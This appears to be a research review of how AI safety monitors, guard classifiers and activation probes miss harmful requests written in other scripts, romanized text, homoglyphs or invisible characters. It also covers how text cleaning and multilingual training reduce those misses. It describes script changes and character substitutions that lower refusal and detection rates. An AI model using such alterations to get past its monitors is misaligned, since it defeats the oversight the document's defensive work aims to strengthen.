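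The benefit depended on how accurately the model decoded the text. Across the 15 combinations, decoding accuracy correlated with the share of the gap closed (0.62). Romanized Arabic was harder to decode than romanized Hindi, and the improvements for Arabic were at most 10 points. In the worst case, Llama 3.2 3B decoded the rewritten English badly, and its refusal rate fell from 74% to 42%.

Counting lost refusals overstates the harm in this test too, because when a decoding error turned a harmful word into a harmless one, the model answered the harmless version. With romanized Arabic, no more than 2% of any model's replies after decoding contained specific harmful content.

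Bin Safi doesn't regard decoding as a substitute for safety training, because anyone who can make the decoding fail can defeat the safeguard. The test measured the model's own refusals and didn't include a separate monitor after the decoding step.

### Would stronger models behave the same way?

Results from models with up to 27 billion parameters may not carry over to today's strongest models, because they depended heavily on how well a model could read the rewritten text. Across the ten models, those that engaged more often with harmless requests in romanized Arabic also tended to refuse harmful ones more often. The correlation was 0.96, although ten models are a small sample.

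The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, refused between 74% and 86% of the rewritten requests, depending on the form, while Gemma 2 2B refused between 4% and 40%. But on romanized Arabic, Gemma 3 27B also had the highest rates among the ten models of on-topic answers (14.0%) and of replies with specific harmful content (4.0%). It both refused and answered more requests because it could read more of them.

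A frontier model probably reads romanized text much better than any of these. It may recognise a harmful request and refuse it as it would in ordinary script, or it may answer competently where a weaker model would drift off topic. In the second case, the low rate of harmful replies would no longer be reassuring, because it was due in large part to misreading. Bin Safi tested no frontier models and so can't say which is more likely. The study suggests that safety training in several scripts would help models that read rewritten text well, but wouldn't directly fix the misreading in weaker ones.

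Stronger models may represent different spellings more similarly, as the larger Gemma 3 models did with the two Serbian scripts, and that would help a monitor. But each harmful request the monitor missed would matter more, because a stronger model could respond to it more capably.

### Which monitors have researchers tested directly?

The most direct evidence comes from text classifiers, because the Urdu and Bangla studies recorded their decisions about harmful text in different scripts. Most research on activations measures how well two groups of prompts separate, or how confident a probe is, in research models, and does not record a monitor's decisions. Karne did count misses by single labelled features and found them more frequent in Serbian Cyrillic than in Serbian Latin, but the sentences were harmless.

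The published tests behind Google's deployed Gemini monitor don't separate results by language or script, but they show that it is risky to generalise from one change of form to another. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed far more attacks after a model rewrote them as stories. But it missed only 2.4% of the short attack prompts when they were altered with publicly known jailbreaks, fewer than in their plain form, perhaps because the jailbreaks themselves looked suspicious. A change of script could likewise make the probe miss more attacks or fewer.

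*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a recent paper from Reflection AI, evaluates a probe with about 350,000 parameters that reads activations from the company's own model, Beam. Reflection AI set the threshold to flag at most 5% of innocent sessions in its validation data. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in long sessions with AI agents and 78.7% of single harmful requests from an outside test set. It also did worse on real user traffic than on the synthetic sessions.

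The main tests therefore cover several kinds of unfamiliar text, but none explicitly involves a change of language or script. The paper also compares the designs of probes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No known public test has run any of these probes on the same content in two scripts.

Such a test would need careful labelling. Reflection AI used a language model to label passages as harmful or not, both for training the probe and for scoring it. The models in the Urdu study sometimes classified a post as normal in Urdu and harmful in English. If a labelling model makes the same mistake, a probe trained on its labels will learn to pass that content, and a test scored with those labels will count the miss as correct.

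## Which ways of cleaning up text before monitoring hold up?

Cleaning works well against look-alike letters and invisible characters, as long as the developer planned for those characters. It does almost nothing against a message written in another alphabet. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that read text, and much of that from detectors of AI-written text, which aren't safety monitors. Cleaning may also help a monitor that reads activations, depending on whether the monitored model receives the cleaned text or the original.

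### What each stage is for

A typical pipeline has four stages. Suppose someone sends the word "map" with a full-width m, a Cyrillic а and an invisible non-joiner between them.

| Stage | Purpose | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normalization (NFKC) | Replaces variants of the same character, such as full-width letters | Latin m, non-joiner, Cyrillic а, Latin p |
| 2. Removal of invisible characters | Rejoins words that hidden characters split | Latin m, Cyrillic а, Latin p |
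| 3. Homoglyph folding | Replaces look-alikes with the letters they imitate | Latin m, a, p |
| 4. Script check | Finds words that still mix scripts, perhaps because the folding table has gaps | Latin only, so no warning |

No cleanup step can replace another. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), homoglyphs fooled a detector of AI-written text 41% of the time, and NFKC didn't change that figure. A table of common look-alikes cut it to 2%. The detector was poor: at its default threshold, it also labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. But NFKC's lack of effect is expected, because it doesn't change Cyrillic letters.

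In the example, the script check finds nothing because the third stage has already removed the evidence. A developer who wants to know whether a message contained odd characters has to run the check on the original text too, and keep the result.

### A small table of look-alikes can beat a large one

Homoglyph folding needs a table that maps each look-alike to the letter it imitates. Unicode publishes a confusables table, but it is meant for comparing strings, and the skeleton algorithm that uses it garbles ordinary text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) ran nine detectors of AI-written text on documents containing homoglyphs, and compared cleaning with the full Unicode table to cleaning with a curated table of only 47 pairs.

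| | 47 pairs | Full Unicode table |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection of altered AI-written text | 86–104% of its usual rate | Did not recover |
| Detectors that accused more authors of unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The larger table removed far more of the substituted characters but still did worse, probably because it also rewrites ordinary characters, including the letter m, and so fills English text with misspellings. The small table restored only 31% of the altered documents exactly, but its output was close enough to the original text for the detectors to work.

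Unicode also publishes a narrower list, intentional.txt, of characters that typefaces with a harmonised design often draw identically (*Stringalign*, 2026). It may be a better starting point for folding, though it too includes letters needed to write Russian.

### Baszta, a Polish safety classifier

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) reports the clearest test on a safety classifier. The classifier, also called Baszta, is a small model that reads Polish text and decides separately whether it contains hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm. Górski and colleagues altered 520 prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's decisions changed. They then repeated the test with a program that cleaned the text before the classifier read it. The program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, removes spaces inside words, shortens runs of repeated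 letters and turns digits that stand for letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and genuine numbers alone.

| Alteration | Decisions changed, no cleaning | Decisions changed, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
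| Several of these at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Mean | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Cleaning undid the homoglyphs completely and cut the average by about two-thirds. It did much less when several alterations occurred together, probably because one alteration can stop the program from recognising another. Cleaning didn't change the figures for missing accents because the program is designed not to restore them.

Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop". They reversed alterations they had made themselves, and three of the six were also in the classifier's training data. The result therefore shows that cleaning works on changes the developers can generate, but not what would happen if somebody adapted to the program.

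The test also used only harmful prompts, 520 in all, so it can't show whether cleaning makes the classifier flag more innocent messages. This would be useful to know for Baszta, which already had a false positive rate of 85.5% on one public collection of Polish posts.

### Where cleaning recovered only part of the loss

*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) reports a less clear-cut result for a privacy filter, which replaces names, account numbers and other personal details in a prompt with placeholders before an AI agent reads it. Ma and colleagues measured exposure, the share of personal details that get through. The April 2026 version of the paper compares a simple filter that searches for fixed patterns with their own, which folds look-alikes first.

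| Change to the prompt | Exposure, simple filter | Exposure, filter with folding |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 94.1% | 43.9% |
| Mixed languages | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Paraphrase | 47.6% | 47.6% |

Folding cut the exposure from homoglyphs by more than half, to 43.9%, but that is still far above the 9.3% in the paper's main tests on ordinary prompts. The two filters differ in more than folding, but the identical figures for mixed languages and paraphrase suggest that folding accounts for most of the improvement. Ma and colleagues plan to test a wider range of look-alikes, since their program handles only one-to-one substitutions.

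The filter behind the cleaning step also matters. In a later version of the paper, Ma and colleagues tested a filter with a learned detector. Its exposure was 8.1% on unaltered text and between 8.2% and 13.8% when only the bytes changed, but it rose to between 45.5% and 72.9% when the alterations changed the spelling or broke words into different tokens.

### Clean the message, not the training data

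Even if cleaning text helps at the moment of checking, cleaning the training data in the same way can backfire, as Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. DeBERTa-ConPara detects AI-written text and isn't a safety monitor, but the experiment separates the two uses of cleaning unusually well.

Much of its training data came from RAID, a collection in which each text appears unaltered and in eleven altered versions. Three of the alterations only substitute or insert characters: homoglyphs, invisible characters and extra spaces. Cleaning turns all three back into the original text, so a standard deduplication step then deletes them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, this removed 35.4%, including every example of those three alterations.

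Mady and colleagues trained one detector on raw text and another on cleaned text, then tested both on each kind of text. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Tested on raw text | Tested on cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw text | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Trained on cleaned text | 79.48% | 94.52% |

The detector did worst when it was trained on cleaned text and tested on raw text, because its training text contained none of the alterations. It caught 11.05% of texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with invisible characters. Training on raw text raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%. Cleaning the test texts as well brought both to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text.

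The evidence for cleaning at the moment of use is strong because each row compares the same trained detector with itself. The evidence on training data is weaker. Results from three training runs that differed only in their random starting points varied by up to 10.68 percentage points, so the gap between 96.57% and 94.52% could be chance. The gap between 93.78% and 79.48% is harder to attribute to chance, but the detector trained on cleaned text also had fewer examples, which may explain part of it.

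Cleaning also did not worsen detection on text without such alterations. On two other collections of English text, the detector's AUC and its detection rate at 1% false positives were the same to four decimal places with and without cleaning.

A developer of a safety monitor might reasonably do the same, keeping altered examples in the training data while also cleaning incoming messages. The monitor would then have some protection against look-alikes missing from the table.

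### Which text does the monitored model read?

Feature-based monitors raise a problem that text classifiers don't. The argument below is an inference from how these monitors work, because all the experiments above used programs that read text.

If a developer cleans only the copy of a message that goes to a separate text classifier, a probe on the main model's activations gives the same score as before. The classifier receives "map" in plain Latin letters, but the main model still receives the original, with its Cyrillic а, and computes the same activations. Cleaning helps the probe only if the cleaned text goes through a model whose activations the probe reads.

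| Where the cleaned text goes | Activations the monitor can use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| To a separate text classifier only | Those for the original text | The activation monitor gains nothing |
| To the main model, in place of the original | Those for the cleaned text | Cleaning mistakes affect the reply |
| Through a model a second time, for monitoring only | Those for both | More computation |

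Sending only the cleaned text to the main model is the simplest way to make the monitor and the model read the same text. Ma and colleagues' privacy filter passes the agent only the filtered prompt. But users sometimes care about the exact characters. A programmer may ask why two variable names don't match when one contains a stray Cyrillic letter, and a model that receives only the cleaned text can't find it.

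The model can read the cleaned copy in a second pass without answering it, which leaves the reply unchanged and lets the monitor score those activations too. The extra pass gives up some of the compute that probes save. Rakuten's detector of personal data suggests an arrangement that needs less compute, in which a small model runs beside the main one and a probe reads the small model's activations. A developer could also run the second pass only when cleaning has changed the text, which would be rare in ordinary English. A monitor that covers replies still needs the activations from the original pass, because the user receives the reply from that pass.

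Cleaning can also come too late in a cascade. If only the second stage receives cleaned text, cleaning can't help with a message that the probe has already let through.

### What cleaning costs people who write in other scripts

The two most successful folding programs were built for Polish and English, which both use Latin letters. Applied to every message, they would damage text in other alphabets. Folding turns the ordinary Serbian word "вода" into a word with Cyrillic consonants and Latin vowels, which is the kind of mixture it was meant to remove. The tokenizer will probably split that word into fragments, so a monitor that worked on Serbian text may stop working once the text is folded.

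A narrower rule is to fold only words that already mix scripts. This changes "map" with a Cyrillic а to ordinary Latin text and leaves "вода" as it is, but it also leaves words written entirely in look-alikes, such as сахар. The same choice arises with domain names in browsers, but a message usually has more context. If the rest of the sentence is Russian, сахар almost certainly means sugar.

Mady and colleagues' pipeline strips accents, which does little harm in English but can change words in other languages. Unicode treats the Cyrillic й as и with an accent, so the pipeline turns the Russian word чай (tea) into чаи (teas). It also deletes some Devanagari vowel signs because they belong to the same Unicode category as accents, so the Hindi word पुल (bridge) becomes पल (moment). Górski and colleagues left Polish accents alone. Mady and colleagues' pipeline also deletes every invisible formatting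 character, including some that Persian and Sinhala need. They tested only English and say it is an open question whether their approach would work for other scripts.

Script checks can flag harmless text from people who mix scripts every day, in words such as USB-кабель. It is therefore better to look more closely at text containing a mixed-script word than to block it.

Cleaning can keep some innocent writers from being wrongly flagged. Text may pick up invisible characters without its author knowing, for example when copied from a web page. Shill and Nandi set each detector to flag 1% of ordinary human documents, then inserted invisible characters into those documents. One detector flagged 98.5% of them, and cleaning brought the figure back to 1.0%. *NormDetect* (2026) describes a detector that cleans text first and reports testing it on 1,000 human documents with ten edits that kept the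 wording. The detector flagged no documents after nine of the edits and one document after the other.

However, cleaning removes signs that someone may be trying to get past a filter, such as a Cyrillic letter in an English word. Keeping the original text and a record of the changes preserves those signs. Shill and Nandi cite an earlier detector that also gives its classifier the difference between the raw and cleaned text. This input would need separate testing for each script, because invisible joiners, which are suspicious in English, are part of correct spelling in Sinhala.

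### When the whole message is in another alphabet

Folding matches letters by shape, so it can't turn "voda" into "вода". To put such a message in a form the monitor can handle, a program has to identify the message's language, then either convert the text to that language's usual script (back-transliteration) or translate it, and each step can add errors.

Programs that identify a text's language learn what each language normally looks like. According to *CHALIS* (2026), a set of difficult test cases, a program trained only on Russian in Cyrillic cannot identify Russian in Latin letters, even though the words and grammar are the same. Homoglyphs can also mislead these programs, which is a reason to repair mixed-script words first. If the program picks the wrong language, the next step uses the wrong rules for converting letters, since those rules differ between languages.

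**Back-transliteration** is easy for Serbian, because a fixed mapping connects its two alphabets, but harder for Bangla. Online, speakers of Bangla's regional dialects mostly type in Latin letters, and the romanization merges sounds that the Bangla script keeps apart, such as long and short vowels. A program that converts the text back has to guess which sound the writer meant. In *5-Dialects-BN*, Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based converter. Its character error rate was between 0.14 and 0.21, and only 2% to 14% of its results matched the correct text exactly. Converting the text recovered almost none of the performance that language models had lost to romanization.

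A trained converter might guess better than fixed rules, but it needs training examples. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examines a related task, turning informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. Hand-labelled data exist for only a few languages. Accuracy in each language peaked when a single model covered a few languages and fell steadily as more were added, so training one model for many languages doesn't solve the problem.

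**Translation.** A developer can also translate everything into English and use an English classifier, which is likely to be better than classifiers for other languages. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), this approach had a higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages than the best available original-language classifier trained on a different kind of text. It had a higher AUC in only three of seven languages when the original-language classifier was trained on matching data. Translation helped most for languages with plenty of data and good translation systems, so it helps least where other tools are also weakest. AUC doesn't show how many harmful messages a classifier would miss at a fixed threshold.

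Translation can change the content the classifier is supposed to judge. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation systems can add toxic content or hide it, and that meaning changes most in dialects and mixed-language text.

Romanized text adds another difficulty because the translator has to read it too. Jawad and colleagues gave language models the same Bangla sentences in Bangla script and in Roman letters. The models translated the sentences into English and, separately, judged whether each one was subjective or objective. A higher BLEU score means a translation more closely matches a human one.

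| Model | Translation (BLEU), Bangla script → Latin letters | Classification (F1), Bangla script → Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 → 40.1 | 69.6 → 67.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 → 24.6 | 66.2 → 64.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 → 26.4 | 54.8 → 54.3 |

The two scales aren't directly comparable, and GPT-4o-mini's classification score couldn't fall much because it was already barely better than guessing. For the other two models, romanization made translations noticeably worse but lowered classification scores by only two or three points. If the same holds for harmful content, which Jawad and colleagues didn't test, a model may classify a romanized message more accurately without translating it first.

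## Does training on several scripts make monitors more reliable?

Training a monitor on several scripts makes it much more reliable on those scripts, but may not help with scripts left out of training. The clearest evidence comes from a Bangla classifier that reads text. Monitors that read activations seem to work better on unfamiliar languages, although researchers have published little about their false alarms.

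### One Bangla prompt in three written forms

On average, the six language models in *BanglaShield* missed more unsafe prompts written in Latin letters than in Bangla script, but the gap varied widely between models. Gemma 4 31B missed 47.4% in Bangla script and 49.1% in Latin letters, while Command A+ missed 49.2% and 87.8%.

Existing guard models had the same problem. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on 11 languages, including Bangla in its own script but not romanized Bangla. The guard missed 30.3% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 62.9% of the romanized ones, so training on many languages isn't enough if each appears in only one script.

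The researchers then trained their own classifier, also called BanglaShield. They collected 10,245 prompts from six public sources and sorted them into four levels: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. Each prompt appeared in its original form, as a machine romanization, and as a code-mixed version in which a program had replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. All three versions of a prompt had the same label and went into the same set, either training or test. The 7,172 training prompts thus became 21,516 examples.

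The researchers used these examples to fine-tune MuRIL, a small (237-million-parameter) text model for Indian languages. The last column below shows the average F1 over the four levels.

| Written form | Missed by the six language models | Missed by BanglaShield | BanglaShield's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 47.0% | 0.7% | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 49.1% | 1.0% | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 63.4% | 0.4% | 84.4 |

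No language model scored above 43.9 on any form. But the comparison favours BanglaShield, whose training and test prompts came from the same six sources. Three of those sources contributed only unsafe prompts to the test and one contributed only safe ones. Together, these four supplied 62% of the test prompts, which a classifier could label correctly just by recognising the source.

The romanized results may also be too optimistic. The same program romanized the training and test prompts, whereas people spell romanized words in different ways. Nobody checked the program's output by hand.

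### What BanglaShield costs in false alarms

*BanglaShield* doesn't report a false positive rate for its own classifier, but its other figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 17 of the 698 safe prompts in Bangla script (2.4%) and 23 or 24 of the romanized ones (3.4%). The six language models wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 1.4% of the safe prompts in Bangla script, so BanglaShield's very low miss rate came with somewhat more false alarms.

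The true false-alarm rate could be higher. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are product complaints that the researchers turned into customer-service requests using templates. BanglaShield classified all of these correctly in every form, so its false alarms all fall among the other 122 prompts, where the rate is about 14% in Bangla script and 19% in Latin letters. The difference between the two forms is only six or seven prompts, and some of the "safe" labels may be wrong because the researchers labeled prompts by source category and didn't review them individually.

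### Leaving a script out of training

The researchers also trained versions of the classifier on only one form each, which shows how well it performs when a script is missing from its training data. The numbers are F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
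| Romanized only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

A MuRIL classifier trained on Bangla script lost more than half its score on romanized text, and one trained on romanized text did nearly as badly on Bangla script. This happened even though MuRIL's developers had already trained the model on pairs of original and transliterated text. General training on both scripts evidently wasn't enough, and the classifier also needed labelled safety examples in each.

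DeBERTa-ConPara, the detector of AI-written text, similarly missed most texts with homoglyphs when its training data contained none. The test of Baszta, the Polish classifier, is less informative here because half of the test's alterations were also in the training data.

### How OmniGuard looks for a shared representation

OmniGuard reads activations. Its designers looked for the layer where a prompt's language matters least and trained a classifier there, as Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) describe in *OMNIGUARD*. (The conference version has the title *MULTIGUARD*.) The method has four steps:

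1. Run English sentences and their translations through a model, in this case Llama 3.3 70B, and average each sentence's activations over its tokens.
2. At every layer, calculate a universality score: the average similarity between sentences and their translations, minus the average similarity between sentences that aren't translations of each other.
3. Choose the layer with the highest score.
4. Train a small neural network on that layer's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

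Suppose that at one layer an English sentence about water has a similarity of 0.8 to its Serbian translation and 0.3 to other Serbian sentences. The score is the difference, 0.5. The subtraction is necessary because all sentences may have similar activations at some layers, regardless of meaning.

The most accurate classifier was at layer 57 of 81. It averaged 73.4% accuracy on four sets of toxic and harmless text, compared with 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer. This fits the evidence from Serbian and Hindi that a model's first and last layers depend more on script than the layers between them.

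For training, Verma, Hines and colleagues translated 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful. They used 73 "languages", 20 of which were ciphers or other artificial encodings, and trained on 37 while holding back 36. Average accuracy was 84.9% over all 73 languages and 81.9% over the 36 held back.

These averages combine two kinds of test set. A guard that flags almost nothing scored below 0.2% on five of the seven sets and about 50% on the other two. Those five must therefore consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, while about half of the texts in the other two must be harmless. The next table averages each group separately. It also includes PolyGuard, an existing guard that Verma, Hines and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 37 languages.

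| Test sets | OmniGuard, all 73 languages | OmniGuard, languages held back | Fine-tuned PolyGuard, languages held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with harmful prompts only | 88.4% | 85.8% | 75.9% |
| Two with harmful and harmless texts | 75.9% | 72.1% | 73.2% |

OmniGuard caught nearly as many harmful prompts in languages it hadn't trained on as in those it had. It beat PolyGuard on harmful prompts alone, but not on test sets that mixed harmful and harmless text. Verma, Hines and colleagues report no false positive rate, but if OmniGuard caught 85.8% of the harmful texts in the mixed sets, it must have flagged about 42% of the harmless ones. This estimate is rough because the mixed sets contain toxic comments, which may be harder or easier to catch than harmful requests.

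Seven of the 24 natural languages that OmniGuard holds out for testing, including Hebrew, Armenian and Amharic, use scripts that none of the training languages use. The published averages don't separate these seven from the rest, so the loss for a new script could be larger than three points.

The classifier did much worse on an unfamiliar alteration. When it had trained only on English and the test requests looked like pieces of computer code, its accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. Fewer than five examples of each kind of alteration raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. Developers can fix such failures with a few examples, but only after they have noticed them.

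### English data or data in the target language?

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured what a developer loses by training only on English. They built toxicity classifiers from the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B, using texts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and Chinese. They summed each feature's activation over all the tokens in a text and counted the feature as active if the total exceeded 1.

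Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers trained in the target language always did better than English-trained ones, which scored 15–20% lower in F1 on Spanish, Russian and German. Spanish and German use Latin letters, so a change of script can't explain most of that loss. Translating the texts into English first didn't beat training in the original language, and the gap stayed about the same when they cut the amount of training data.

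SAE features also did better than raw activations, with F1 scores of about 0.85–0.90 against 0.80–0.85. But the SAE classifiers used every token and the activation probes used only the last, so the difference may be due more to pooling than to SAEs.

A little data in the target language can be enough to train a usable probe. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) used 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts in each of 16 languages. At every layer, they looked for the direction that most separated the two groups' averages, relative to the spread within each group. They chose the best layer using another 100 prompts and trained a linear probe there.

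With Llama 3.2 3B, one type of linear probe had F1 scores ranging from 0.75 in Arabic to 0.835 in German. If half the test prompts were unsafe, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.67, so the Arabic probe was only modestly useful. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each language and never tested one on another language, so their results don't show how well a probe works on a script missing from its training data.

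Data in the target language may also help less if the model has had little safety training in that language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended earlier work on the refusal direction to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, all usually written in Cyrillic. Directions taken from languages in which the model was strongly misaligned didn't reliably control refusals in any language tested. The experiment tested refusals, so a probe trained to detect harm might still work.

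### Resetting the threshold for a new language

An easier option is to keep a probe trained on widely used languages and change only its threshold. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tested this with a direction calculated from ten such languages and applied to six others, four of which (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala) are written in scripts that none of the ten use.

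Although harmful prompts scored lower in the six languages, one or two labelled examples of each kind were often enough to find a better threshold. In a related test on Gemma, a small classifier retrained with examples from one of the six languages did almost as well on the other five (average F1 of 0.908) as on the same language (0.912). For Llama the scores were 0.628 and 0.804, so it isn't safe to assume that examples from one rare language will work as well for another.

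Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the harmless prompts in such tests are too easy. A probe can separate a harmful request from an everyday instruction by style or vocabulary without recognising harm. They trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, once with everyday instructions and once with harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. The table gives some of the AUC values for Qwen2.5 7B.

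| Language | Script | Everyday harmless prompts | Harmful-sounding harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | Latin | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe did much worse on Swahili than on Mandarin or Hindi, although Swahili uses Latin letters. The probe's ranking seems to depend more on how much of a language the model was trained on than on whether its script resembles that of English.

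Machine translation may account for part of the drop, since a phrase that merely sounds harmful in English can become ambiguous in Amharic. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English to check the translations. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored nearly the same, but AUC fell by 0.208 for Telugu and by less than 0.04 for the other two. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, though the score measures overlapping strings of characters and could miss a lost double meaning.

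Both findings can be right. A new threshold is enough when the probe still generally scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. With an AUC of 0.561, no threshold will help, because one that catches most harmful prompts will also flag nearly as large a share of the harmless ones.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | What it needs | Tested on scripts or alterations left out? | Tested against an opponent who adapts? |
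|---|---|---|---|
| Adding transliterated text to the training data | Labelled text and a reliable converter | Yes. BanglaShield's F1 fell by about half on a missing script | No |
| Training a probe on multilingual data | Labelled prompts in many languages and access to activations | Yes. OmniGuard lost about three points on new languages, but failed on code until it had examples | No |
| Training the SAE on several languages | A large amount of unlabelled text, and a new monitor built on the new features | No | No |
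| Aligning the model's representations | Further training of the model itself | Not for safety monitors | No |

Transliterated text is easy to produce for Serbian but harder for languages without a fixed romanization. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a way to produce romanized text in 12 Indian languages for training general-purpose models. The developers translated English documents into each language's own script, then had a model convert the result to Latin letters, with checks on meaning and script. Having a model convert English directly to romanized text had produced more invented content and more leftover English. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) provides 2.7 million pairs of native and romanized text, which could also help. But converted text only adds new spellings to the training data, not new kinds of harmful request.

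Multilingual probes need checked labels in every language. Broader training can also take a lot of computation, as Google DeepMind found when it added long prompts to a Gemini probe's training data. An SAE, by contrast, needs no labels. The nearest example of the third approach in use is Rakuten's SAE, which was trained on English and Japanese, but Goodfire didn't test it on a script outside its training data.

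The fourth approach changes the monitored model. According to the survey *Scripts Through Time* (2026), developers usually add a contrastive loss, which here penalises the model during training when two spellings of the same text have dissimilar activations. This loss would push a model to represent "voda" and "вода" alike while keeping both distinct from unrelated words. A monitor trained on one spelling might then recognise the other.

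Even when a model represents translated sentences similarly, training on one language may not help it with another. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 one-billion-parameter models on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, or on English paired with one of the others. For each choice of languages, they varied only the tokenizer. Tokenizers that gave these languages a larger share of their vocabulary made the early and middle layers represent translated sentences much more similarly, but they didn't make adding English to the training data any more helpful for the other language. With every tokenizer, adding English improved performance in French, left German roughly unaffected, and made Arabic and Chinese worse.

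Von Rad and colleagues conclude that a barrier between scripts remains even with a fair tokenizer. But Arabic and Chinese differ from English in much more than script, so the experiment doesn't show that script alone causes the barrier. The researchers also measured how well models predict text, and a safety probe might benefit from closer representations even if general training doesn't. A developer who aligns a model's representations of different scripts still has to measure the monitor's miss rate in each script.

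No published test of these approaches appears to include an opponent who sees the monitor's decisions and changes the text in response. Ermellino and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed, single prompts leave this open, and Gallifant and colleagues say that robustness to deliberate attack needs further study. A low miss rate on text romanized by one program is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would catch someone who chooses spellings to evade it.

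### False alarms for people who write in rarer scripts

A monitor can catch more unsafe prompts in a script simply by flagging more prompts in that script, including safe ones. In *BanglaShield*, Meta's Llama Guard 3 was the only existing guard that missed fewer unsafe prompts after romanization. Its miss rate fell from 57.3% to 51.8%, but its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 19.8%.

This would affect many people. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* cites a study of Indian Twitter users in which the share who preferred to mix Hindi and English rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020.

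Because most messages are harmless, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. Suppose people send 1,000 messages in romanized Bangla and ten of them are unsafe. At the rates in *BanglaShield*, the guards would do roughly as follows.

| Guard | Unsafe messages caught, of 10 | Harmless messages flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 5 | 196 |
| IndicGuard | 4 | 47 |
| BanglaShield, at its overall false positive rate | 10 | 33 |
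| BanglaShield, at its rate without the template complaints | 10 | 190 |

The last two rows describe the same classifier. Nobody has measured how much ordinary messages resemble template complaints, so we don't know which row is more realistic.

Developers can avoid one cause of false alarms by romanizing safe training examples as well as harmful ones. If they romanize only the harmful examples, a classifier can learn to treat Latin letters in a Bangla message as a sign of harm. BanglaShield converted every prompt, safe or unsafe, into all three forms, so the script gave no clue to the label.

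Lowering the threshold for a script with many misses is riskier. It catches more harmful messages, but the extra false alarms affect only people who write in that script. The new threshold may also work poorly on their ordinary messages. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), thresholds set on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Setting a separate threshold for romanized Bangla therefore requires a good sample of harmless romanized Bangla messages, including some about crime, illness and violence.
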